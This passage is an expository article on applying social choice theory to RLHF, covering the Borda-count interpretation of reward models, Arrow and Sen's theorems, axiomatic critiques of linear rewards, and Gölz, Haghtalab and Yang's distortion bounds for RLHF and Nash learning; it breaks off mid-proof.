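# Kunhe Yang's distortion analysis and the use of social choice theory in AI alignment

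## The 2024 case for treating alignment as a voting problem

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. For chatbots, much of this work involves training a language model on the judgments of many people, who compare its responses and pick the ones they prefer. These people often disagree. Since 2023, some researchers have used social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, to work out how training handles these disagreements. The central question is whether a model trained this way satisfies its users even on average and, if not, how much satisfaction they lose.

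Kunhe Yang is a computer scientist who wrote the most direct answer, the 2025 paper *Distortion of AI Alignment*, with Paul Gölz and Nika Haghtalab. In December 2025 she was a fifth-year doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, advised by Haghtalab (ACM SIGecom Exchanges, *EC Profiles*, 2025). Berkeley's AI research lab lists her among its 2026 graduates, with postdoctoral research at Stanford as her next step (BAIR, 2026). Her views on the subject appear mostly in the joint paper. In a short summary for the 2025 profile, she also writes that the standard training method "can systematically misrepresent the average human utilities of diverse users".

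### How a model learns from comparisons

That standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer starts with a language model, called the reference policy, that has already learned to write from a large body of text. People choose between two responses to a prompt. The developer uses many of these choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives any response a single score, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well.

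The reward model is reliable only for responses fairly similar to the ones people compared, so the developer also keeps the trained model from drifting too far from the reference policy. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives response y, π_ref(y) is the same probability under the reference policy, and the sum runs over all responses. It is zero if the two models behave identically. If the trained model always gives a response that the reference policy gave one time in a hundred, it is ln 100, or about 4.6. A KL limit is a ceiling on this number.

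To get from choices to scores, the developer needs an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write u(x) for the utility of response x, meaning how good it is for one particular user on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance that this user prefers x to y is then

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The parameter β sets how reliably choices follow utilities. Suppose u(x) is 0.8 and u(y) is 0.4. With β = 5, the user picks x about 88% of the time, since σ(2) ≈ 0.88. With β = 1 that falls to 60%, and with β = 20 the user picks y less than once in a thousand comparisons. (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang call β the temperature, but a higher β means less randomness, the opposite of temperature in physics.) The developer never sees the utilities. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, with the difference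 in scores used in place of β(u(x) − u(y)).

### One score for people who disagree

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that all of this assumes one true reward function behind everyone's choices and treats departures from it as noise. If sixty of a hundred people always choose x over y and the other forty always choose y, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(60/40), about 0.41. The gap would be the same if all hundred had identical tastes and each chose x six times in ten, so the fit cannot distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency in each person's choices. In both cases x gets the higher score, and without a KL limit the language model learns to give x to everybody, which in the first case means the sixty outvote the forty.

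With more than two responses, each response's score depends on its record against all the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that these scores follow the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others across all voters. A developer who fits one reward model to many people's preferences has therefore chosen a voting rule, even if unintentionally.

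The choice matters because reasonable rules disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Under the Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses the head-to-head majorities, which form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). It drops the narrowest majority, A's win over B, so B wins.

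Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any rule that always produces a consistent collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair of options only by how people rank that pair must make one person a dictator. Conitzer and colleagues draw the general lesson from later research that the condition about pairs, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, should be given up. That leaves many rules to choose from.

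### What Conitzer and colleagues propose

The twelve authors include AI researchers (Vincent Conitzer, Stuart Russell), philosophers (Wesley Holliday, Eric Pacuit) and a mathematician (William Zwicker). Their position paper grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023 and appeared in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. It sets an agenda and contains no experiments or theorems about a training method.

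Much of the agenda concerns who gives feedback and in what form, before anyone aggregates it. Developers had mostly recruited raters through crowdwork platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing a representative sample of everyone the system affects, using methods developed for selecting citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect or appoint representatives. They also want feedback to be natural to give, to reveal something about people's values, and to be usable for training. Free-text comments met the first two criteria, but developers could not train on them with the methods of 2024. Sorting responses alphabetically would be natural and usable for training, but it would reveal nothing about people's values.

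For counting the votes, they propose making the hidden voting rule explicit. In one version, a jury ranks the same set of responses, the developer chooses a voting rule to merge the rankings, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. In another, the developer fits a model that predicts people's ratings from their characteristics, simulates ratings for a representative population, and combines those into a reward. They also sketch a version without fine-tuning, in which the pretrained model writes many candidate responses to each user request, a similar predictive model estimates how a representative set of people would rate them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The simulated versions need far less human labor per decision, but their votes are predictions, so when the model predicts someone's ratings badly, it can record a vote that person would never have cast.

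One candidate property for the voting rule is independence of clones, which requires that adding a near-copy of one option should not change whether a different option wins. In the paper's illustration, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed separately and its supporters split evenly between them, each floor gets 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins under plurality voting with 48%. The Borda count can instead favor the duplicated option. Suppose a hundred people vote, the Indian restaurant's two floors are listed separately, and everyone slightly prefers its ground floor to the other. The ground floor then gets 148 points to the Chinese restaurant's 104, so the minority's choice wins because it is listed twice. Language models often produce near-duplicate responses, so this is a practical concern for training methods that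 amount to a Borda count.

They also worry about strategic voting. If one rater thinks a response deserves a 3 out of 10 and two others give it a 6, honest ratings average 5. By reporting 0, the first rater can lower the average to 4, closer to the 3 they want. Taking the median removes the incentive in this case because it stays at 6 either way. They are less sure about anonymity, the principle that everyone's vote counts the same, since a developer might have grounds to give experienced raters more weight.

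The position paper responds most fully to the objection that feedback from a more diverse group will be inconsistent and make the resulting system erratic. It acknowledges that naive vote counting can produce contradictions. Suppose a model should give an output only if it is both safe and helpful. One evaluator thinks an output is safe but unhelpful, another thinks it is helpful but unsafe, and a third thinks it is both safe and helpful. One majority then finds the output safe and another finds it helpful, but a majority opposes giving it. The paper answers that social choice theorists have long studied this problem and have remedies, such as allowing only consistent collective judgments and choosing the one closest to what people reported. This refutes the claim that diverse input must produce incoherent behavior, but the paper doesn't say which of the many consistent procedures a developer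 should use.

The paper mostly leaves two other difficulties open. First, people may not have well-defined preferences to report, and a developer who tries to correct for their biases could throw away real information or use the correction as a pretext for removing inconvenient answers. Second, when people disagree deeply, it may be better to build several systems for different groups, but this could divide people unnecessarily or create AIs with conflicting goals.

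### How far the theorems reach

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), Mishra had already drawn a much bleaker conclusion from the same field. Besides Arrow's theorem, he uses Amartya Sen's proof that no rule can handle every possible set of preferences, respect unanimity, and also give at least two people the final say over some private matter of their own.

Sen's original case has two people and one risqué novel. Prude would rather nobody read it, but would sooner read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next like to read it himself, and likes it least if nobody does. If Prude decides about his own reading, "nobody" beats "Prude reads". If Lewd decides about his, "Lewd reads" beats "nobody". But both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the collective preference runs in a circle and every outcome loses to another. (Mishra's own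 illustration, with statements about a political party, does not generate such a circle; the theorem holds regardless.)

From this, Mishra concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". He recommends that developers publish the voting rule they use and build models aligned to particular groups of users.

The conclusion is stronger than the theorems support. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can meet all his conditions at once, but the Borda count implicit in RLHF violates one of them without making anyone a dictator. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, call it naive to infer from Arrow that direct public input is untenable, because the properties worth insisting on depend on the decision. Sen's theorem matters most where a single outcome has to serve everyone. A chatbot can answer different users differently, and Dai and Fleisig distinguish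 preferences that a developer can personalize from judgments that must affect all users. Mishra's case for disclosure still holds. Two companies could produce different models from the same feedback by counting it differently, and an outside auditor who did not know the rules would have trouble explaining why.

Dai and Fleisig's main contribution is a list of ways RLHF differs from an election. In an election, a fixed set of voters typically ranks a short list of candidates, and the count produces a winner. In RLHF, the options are all possible prompts paired with all possible responses. Each rater sees a tiny sample of these, the raters may not resemble the users, and the result has to be a function that can score responses nobody has rated. Some familiar requirements, such as avoiding ties, then have no clear meaning, and others need rewriting. Unanimity, for instance, has to cover unseen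 responses and unseen voters. If everyone in the population values one response above another by more than some margin, the scores must differ by more than that margin too.

They also worry less than Conitzer and colleagues about strategic voting, since one rater has little influence over a function fitted to a vast space of responses. That seems right for ordinary RLHF but is less convincing for the small juries that Conitzer and colleagues propose, where each member would have a substantial share of the vote.

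Dai and Fleisig's other suggestion, which turned out to matter more, is to bring the idea of distortion to RLHF. Besides checking voting rules against requirements, theorists measure their distortion, which is roughly how much utility a rule can lose in the worst case because it uses only votes. Dai and Fleisig explain that the idea does not carry over directly because the options are infinite and people's choices are noisy. They suggest averaging over the noise and taking the worst case over hidden differences between what raters reward and what they care about, but they calculate nothing themselves. In their acknowledgments, they thank Gölz and Haghtalab, who worked out a version of the idea with Yang a year later.

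### Whether preferences are the right thing to combine

So far everyone has assumed that preferences are what a developer should combine. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject that. They start from the best-known argument for it, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI system obey the standard axioms of rational choice, that people share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of individual ones,

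U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

and with equal weights, maximizing this sum is the same as maximizing average utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the premises. People often find options incomparable, in which case no single utility function describes them, and comparing one person's gain with another's loss takes a moral argument that utility theory cannot supply.

They also argue that the answers developers collect may not measure what the developers care about. Most users may say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but although this is decent evidence that they would enjoy it, it is poor evidence about whether the model should do it. If most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, weighting raters equally will train that insensitivity into the model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its role,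 such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate them.

The best reply is that people who negotiate standards also disagree about them, and still need a procedure for deciding. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely grant this. They treat the collected preferences as information, and some of their alternatives are rules for combining it, such as a veto for copyright holders or extra weight for those whom a harm affects most. Conitzer and colleagues note that social choice covers judgments about propositions as well as preferences, and they describe a design in which people first choose ethical principles, which then act as the voters.

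This defends the use of voting theory better than it defends average utility as the goal. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure success by average utility, so they need the comparisons between people that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question. They can still argue that developers who train on preferences ought to accept satisfying users on average as a minimal requirement, and that a method that doesn't meet it fails by its own standard.

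## Two diagnoses of the reward model: hidden context and broken axioms

Before Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measured how much average utility the standard method can lose, two papers explained why a single reward model goes wrong when people disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, attribute the problem to information the reward model never receives. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, attribute it to the narrow range of functions a developer can fit.

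### Hidden context

Hidden context is anything that affects people's comparisons but is not in the data given to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains an assistant for high school students applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes, so when the company asks, most prefer other information to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The assistant therefore learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but hurts low-income students a lot.

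Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 0.05 for 80% of users and raises it by 0.8 for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 0.12, but the response that mentions the grant loses four comparisons out of five. The reward model can't correct for this because its data contain prompts, responses and choices, but no information about who made the choices. The same definition covers raters who follow different instructions, facts available to a rater but not to the model, and human error.

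### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The central theorem describes an ideal case with unlimited data, in which people compare every pair of responses equally often and the reward model can be any function at all. Let p(a, c) be the share of comparisons in which response a beats response c, and let r(a) be the fitted score of a. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to r(a) is zero, which gives

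Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over every other response c. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for a, counting one contest against each rival, and the right side is the number it actually gets. The right side is also the Borda count of a.

We still need to show that a higher Borda count means a higher score. Adding σ(0) = ½ to both sides lets the left-hand sum run over all responses, including a itself. The left side is then the same increasing function of the score for every response, so the scores and the Borda counts rank the responses in the same order. The fit matches each response's Borda count, but it can still mispredict how two particular responses compare.

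*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. With two points for each first place and one for each second place, red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red therefore earns the highest reward, although three of the five people put blue first. Solving the equations for this case gives a reward model that predicts red will beat blue about 58% of the time, but red actually does so 40% of the time.

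Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Adding green changes the winner, even though nobody ranks it first and no one changes their preference between red and blue. It also makes strategic voting possible. If two of the three blue supporters falsely report that they prefer green to red, red drops to 5 points and blue wins with 6.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude that developers should replace the Borda count with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that would choose blue. That follows if the aim is to respect majorities, but the rankings aren't enough to determine which color has the higher average utility. Suppose the three blue supporters value blue at 1 and red at 0.9, while the other two value red at 1 and blue at 0. Red then averages 0.94 and blue 0.6. If instead the blue supporters value red at only 0.1 and the other two value blue at 0.9, blue averages 0.96 and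 red 0.46, and all five rankings can stay the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result that no deterministic method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank responses by average utility. Their proof assumes that each choice is certain once the hidden context is fixed, so a comparison shows which response someone prefers but not how strongly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang instead assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose less consistently when they care less, so their choices carry some information about the strength of their preferences.

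The Borda count ranks responses by average utility if people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every response, independently of one another. It can fail to do so when some responses divide people more than others. In one of the paper's examples, rescaled here to run from 0 to 1, option a is worth 1 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest. Option b is worth 0.3 to 90% and 0.1 to the others, and option c is worth 0.2 to everyone. Option a has the highest average utility, 0.6 against 0.28 for b and 0.2 for c, and it beats each of them with 60% of the vote. But b beats c with 90%, which gives b the highest Borda count, so the reward model ranks b first even though its average utility is less than half that of a.

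This happens because each person in effect contributes to a response's Borda count the percentage of responses they like less than it. Converting utilities to percentiles usually compresses the extremes. That hurts the low-income students, for whom the grant matters enormously, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that it can also be a safeguard, since catering to a small group with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

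### Learning a spread of scores

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores in place of a single number. In the simpler version the model outputs an average score μ and a spread s for each response, and the chance that a beats b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, which they call categorical, spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. The spread is meant to capture differences between people or between criteria, so it need not shrink to zero as the data grow.

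A developer can use the spread in two ways. A wide spread flags a response that people probably disagree about, and across a whole dataset the developer can calculate

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average of s²),

the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain. A low r² suggests a lot of hidden context. The developer can also optimize cautiously, by rewarding the language model for the low end of each response's range instead of its average.

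The main experiment used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of chatbot conversations. Raters had compared responses in one part of the dataset for helpfulness and honesty, and in the other part for harmlessness. Mixing the two parts makes the criterion hidden context, but at first it could be inferred from the prompts, which differed in kind between the parts. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the original criterion, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its raters. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, as the reward model.

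| Training data | r², average and spread | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the criteria lowered r² in both versions, as it should, but the values themselves are harder to interpret. The r² was 0.53 for the mixed data in one column and for the harmlessness data alone in the other, so a developer with only one dataset and its r² would have trouble telling whether that r² was low.

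Cautious optimization did help with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a chatbot's safety training. The ordinary reward model, trained on the mixed data, scored the harmful response higher in 25% of test cases. The categorical model did so in 13% of cases when responses were scored by the lowest 1% of its range, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. When responses were scored by its average instead, the figure rose to 32%, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

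Caution also favors a response nobody minds over one that most people love and a few dislike, a drawback that this test would not detect. In the Pell Grant case, caution would help only if the fitted spread reflected how much the low-income students stand to lose, which comparisons may not reveal. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the question of when the estimated spreads are accurate.

### When the score must be linear

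The Borda count never reverses a unanimous preference. If everyone ranks a above b, then a beats everything that b beats, and beats b as well. But the Borda theorem assumes the reward model can be any function, and Ge and colleagues show that without this assumption, the model can reverse a unanimous preference.

They study a simplified setting they call linear social choice. A language model turns each response into a fixed list of numbers, its features, and the score must be a weighted sum of those features. Training chooses only the weights. They assume that each person's ranking also comes from some set of weights, so a linear score could reproduce any one person's ranking exactly. Many other rankings can't come from any set of weights. For instance, if three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, no weight puts the middle one first.

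They then test training methods against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response must score higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's pairwise preferences form a consistent ranking that a linear score can produce, the scores must follow that ranking.

The theorem covers methods that add up a penalty ℓ(r(b) − r(a)) for every person who prefers a to b. The Bradley–Terry fit uses ℓ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ). Any such method fails both axioms if its penalty is convex and never decreases as b's score rises relative to a's, except for degenerate penalties that are minimized by scoring everything zero. Methods with strictly convex penalties also fail both axioms, even if the penalty sometimes decreases.

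Their counterexample uses three responses, a, b and c, and a near-copy of each. Two groups disagree about almost everything, but both slightly prefer c′, the near-copy of c, to c itself. (The published proof contains one wrong value, as Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out, but it is correctable. The figures below use a placement of c′ that works.) With two thirds of people in the majority, the Bradley–Terry fit puts a weight of about 0.46 on the first feature and 0.02 on the second:

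| Response | Features | Value to majority | Value to minority | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.48 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, but c′ scores lower. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives the clearest explanation. When people disagree about a pair of responses, a large gap between the two scores adds a heavy penalty for the people who preferred the lower-scored response. Disagreement therefore limits the size of the weights. Within that limit, the fit prioritizes the comparisons that affect the loss most, which are between responses that are far apart. Ranking c above c′ adds only about 0.002 per person to the loss, and the weights that do so reduce the loss by more on other comparisons.

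This matters even though c and c′ are almost the same response, because a reward model applies the same weights when it scores responses that nobody has compared. For example, a new response with features (−1, 2) would be worth 1 more than c to everybody, but the model would score it about 0.4 lower than c.

### The rule that Ge and colleagues construct

One obvious repair is to count each pair once, for whichever response the majority prefers, regardless of the majority's size. Ge and colleagues prove that this restores majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. No linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can satisfy Pareto optimality, although ordinary voting rules with the same restriction can.

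Their own rule starts from the Copeland score, the number of other responses that a response beats by majority vote. First place goes to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear score could rank first without reversing any unanimous preference. The rule then keeps that choice fixed and fills second place in the same way, and so on down the ranking. It satisfies both axioms and two others, which require that a response most people rank first comes first, and that moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose.

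Checking whether a response can take a given place means solving a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. The number of programs grows with the square of the number of responses, which is manageable for hundreds of responses but burdensome for a large preference dataset. The rule also requires data on which response the majority prefers in every pair and whether everyone agrees. Real raters each judge a few pairs, so a developer would have to estimate this by sampling or by predicting each person's full ranking. Ge and colleagues present the work as theory and do not try to outperform existing training methods.

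### Do real labels avoid the problem?

It is puzzling that ordinary RLHF works as well as it does if it violates such basic axioms. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, answer that developers usually ask at most one person to compare each pair of responses. They prove that the reward model then satisfies pairwise majority consistency and, if there is a Condorcet winner (an option that a majority prefers to each other option), gives it the highest score. This second result can apply even when the preferences contain a cycle, because a Condorcet winner can still exist, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes.

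With one label per pair, each response either wins or loses against each rival, so its Borda count is the number of rivals it beats. This number is also its Copeland score, and Copeland's rule respects majorities.

However, the majority in this theorem is a majority of the collected labels, and each pair's label comes from only one person. In the example with five people and three colours, suppose a developer asks one randomly chosen person about each pair. Red always beats green. Blue wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%. The reward model would fit the labels and still favour red more often than blue. So the theorem shows that the reward model is consistent with its labels, but it doesn't show that the model represents the population.

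Xiao and colleagues have a better solution for developers who can collect several labels per pair, which is to replace those labels with a single one decided by majority vote. This makes the reward model follow Copeland's rule for the people who were asked. But it also turns a 51–49 split into a clear win, which discards the little information in the data about strength of preference. The guarantee also holds only if the reward function is unrestricted. With linear scores, the impossibility result of Ge and colleagues still applies, and majority labels can't guarantee Pareto optimality.

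### Richer rewards and better data

The failure comes from restricting the reward function, but Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible function does not guarantee a fix. Scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree can still violate both axioms, and small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights can still violate Pareto optimality. More flexible models need larger examples. For a polynomial of degree d, the example uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear score and 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same holds for transformers, the networks behind language models. Their theorems establish that a dataset causing a violation exists for each kind of model they cover, but not that such datasets are common.

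Changing the data works better. If the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly, the distance between the two responses is the same in every comparison, and at least two people have different tastes, then a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality. A developer can make the distances equal by rescaling. Even coverage is much harder to achieve with hundreds of features, and may require collecting new comparisons.

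Majority consistency fails even with this ideal data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. If 51% of people have one taste and 49% another, the axiom requires the reward to match the larger group's taste exactly, and to switch completely if the other group becomes the majority. A compromise between the two tastes may be better.

They also suggest that the axioms matter most when the voters are principles instead of people, a design that Conitzer and colleagues had sketched. Pareto optimality applies only when voters are unanimous, which thousands of raters rarely are. But three principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness will often favor the same response, and a reward model that scores the other response higher is then clearly wrong.

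Better features don't remove the disagreement either. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess error into a part due to features that fail to distinguish responses and a part due to preferences that no single score can fit. Finer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by separating responses whose majority preferences form a cycle. In the paper's experiments, total excess error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. This can't hold in general for the best possible fit, since a sufficiently flexible model can ignore extra detail, but it suggests that adding features is not a reliable way to make conflicting preferences fit one score.

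Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as they are and try to reduce the violations. Their method adds a small correction to each response's linear score, so that the scores can satisfy all the unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as any cycles allow. A linear program keeps the corrections small. A correction for one response can't be used to score a new one, so the developer keeps only the linear part, and the program also adds a penalty for each comparison that the linear part gets wrong. Unlike the rule of Ge and colleagues, which returns nothing if no linear score respects every unanimous preference, this method always produces an answer.

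They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system for group deliberation, in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements. Using 500 questions at a time, they counted how often the linear scores reversed the group's preference:

| Preferences reversed | Bradley–Terry | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |
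| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The Bradley–Terry column is evidence that reversed unanimous preferences occur outside specially built examples, at a rate of about one in 45. The improvement is large, but it may be smaller for new statements because Nasipuri and colleagues counted violations on the same comparisons they used for fitting. The percentages also weight every reversed preference equally, however much the people concerned cared.

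## What Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved about average satisfaction

A ranking shows which response someone prefers, but not how strongly. In the example with five people and three colours, the same rankings fitted two sets of utilities. Red averaged 0.94 and blue 0.60 in the first set, while red averaged 0.46 and blue 0.96 in the second.

A voting rule that receives only the rankings must treat the two cases alike. If it picks blue, it could have done 1.6 times as well in the first case. If it picks red, it could have done 2.1 times as well in the second. Picking red 41% of the time and blue otherwise lowers the factor to about 1.3 in both cases.

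A method's distortion is the largest such factor over every possible population:

distortion = max (best achievable average utility / average utility the method delivers).

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users might get only a third of the satisfaction they could have had. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out what the distortion can be for RLHF and its alternatives.

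### Distortion in ordinary elections

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) credits Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein with introducing distortion in 2006. In the classical version, each voter's utilities add up to 1, and each voter ranks the options exactly in order of utility.

Plurality voting has the best distortion of any deterministic rule, up to a constant factor, even though it uses only voters' first choices. With m options, at least 1/m of the voters rank the plurality winner first, and each of them values it at 1/m or more. Its average utility is therefore at least 1/m², and since no option can average more than 1, the distortion is at most m².

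The Borda count has no such guarantee. Suppose three groups of equal size rank four options as a, x, b, c; b, x, c, a; and c, x, a, b. Option x is second for everyone and wins the Borda count. It also beats each rival by two votes to one, so any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner picks it too. But if people care only about their first choice, x is worth nothing to anyone, and the distortion is infinite. Gölz and colleagues suggest that results like this partly explain why recent research has moved to a different version of distortion, in which utilities come from distances between voters and candidates.

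Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang keep the original utilities and make two changes. The first is that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so their choices are less consistent when they care less about the difference between the options. At β ≈ 4.6, someone picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. Red then wins 63% of its comparisons with blue in the first colour case and blue wins 75% in the second, so the comparisons distinguish two cases that the rankings could not.

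This assumes that people choose more consistently when they care more about the outcome, which may not be true. Someone might always pick the shorter of two responses while hardly caring about length, and that consistency would count as a strong preference in the model. Someone who chooses carelessly would look the same as someone who has little at stake.

The second change is the KL limit. Distortion compares a method's policy with the best policy under the same limit, so it doesn't measure how much the limit itself lowers average satisfaction. If the reference policy hardly ever gives good responses and the limit is tight, a method could have a distortion of 1 and still leave everyone dissatisfied.

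### A loss that no method can avoid

In an example with β still at about 4.6, 18.7% of users value response a at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 81.3% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. When a comparison includes a, the first group picks a 99% of the time and the second group 38.7% of the time, which averages to 50% across all users. Users have no preference among the other responses, so those comparisons also split evenly.

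Every pair is now split 50–50, so *a* looks no different from the other responses in the data. But its average utility is 0.187, which is 2.3 times the 0.081 of each other response. If there are many responses, a method that can only guess will almost always choose a different one.

The missing factor of 2.3 comes from the S-curve. A preference of 0.1 moves the chance of a choice 11.3 percentage points away from even, while a preference of 1 moves it only 49 points, because the chance can't exceed 100%. The stronger preference therefore counts about 4.3 times as much as the weaker one when it should count ten times as much, and 10/4.3 is about 2.3. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make the general point that win rates can't reliably identify the response with the highest average utility unless the chance of choosing a response rises linearly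 with the difference in utility.

Shrinking the weak preference toward zero and adding more responses pushes the loss up to

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.34 at β ≈ 4.6 and close to β/2 when β is large. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a lower distortion than this, however many users take part. The formula gets worse as people become more consistent, since their choices then reveal less about intensity. As β approaches zero it falls to 1, but each choice is then nearly a coin flip and the developer needs far more of them.

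Several comparisons per user could in principle help. In the example, suppose a user compares a with two other responses, and the choices are independent once the user's utilities are fixed. The user picks a in both comparisons about 31% of the time, compared with 25% if each choice were a fair coin flip. An elaborate rule could use this difference to find a.

For two or more comparisons per user, the theorem therefore needs a condition. With m responses, the method must give at most a 1/m chance to a Condorcet loser, an option that loses to every other option by majority vote. The Borda count and maximal lotteries both meet this condition. The proof slightly raises the other responses' utility so that a, the response that is still best on average, narrowly loses every contest. The method can then choose a with probability at most 1/m. The condition is therefore more natural for someone who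 wants to respect majorities than for someone who wants to maximize average utility.

### Why Nash learning attains the limit

Maximal lotteries is a voting rule that returns a probability distribution over options, chosen so that no other distribution beats it on average in head-to-head comparison. Halpern and colleagues credit Kreweras with introducing the rule and Fishburn with developing it systematically.

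The rule picks a strict Condorcet winner with certainty when there is one, and randomizes when majorities form a cycle. Among the 23 voters in Conitzer and colleagues' example, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. The maximal lottery picks B with probability 7/11, A with 3/11, and C, the Borda winner, with only 1/11. Against A, the lottery has a 7/11 chance of picking B, which loses by 1 vote, and a 1/11 chance of picking C, which wins by 7, so its expected margin is zero. Its expected margins against B and C are also zero.

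Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies the idea to language models. It seeks a policy within the KL limit that no other permitted policy would beat on average when their responses are compared. Maura-Rivero and colleagues showed that NLHF approximates maximal lotteries, and matches them exactly when there is no KL limit. In practice, developers approach the solution through self-play, training the model against opponents generated from its earlier versions.

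Gölz and colleagues give a short proof that NLHF's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable limit. The NLHF policy at least ties with every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. So if x comes from the NLHF policy and y from that best policy, x wins at least half the time on average.

The next step is to turn this win rate into utilities. To the right of zero, the S-curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope L = 1/4. To the left, between −β and zero, it lies below the straight line joining those two points, whose slope is ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. Since utilities are never negative, these two lines give a single bound that holds for every pair of responses:

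p(x beats y) − ½ ≤ β(L · U(x) − ℓ · U(y)),

where U is average utility. We know that the left side is at least zero on average when NLHF plays the best policy. So the right side is too, and

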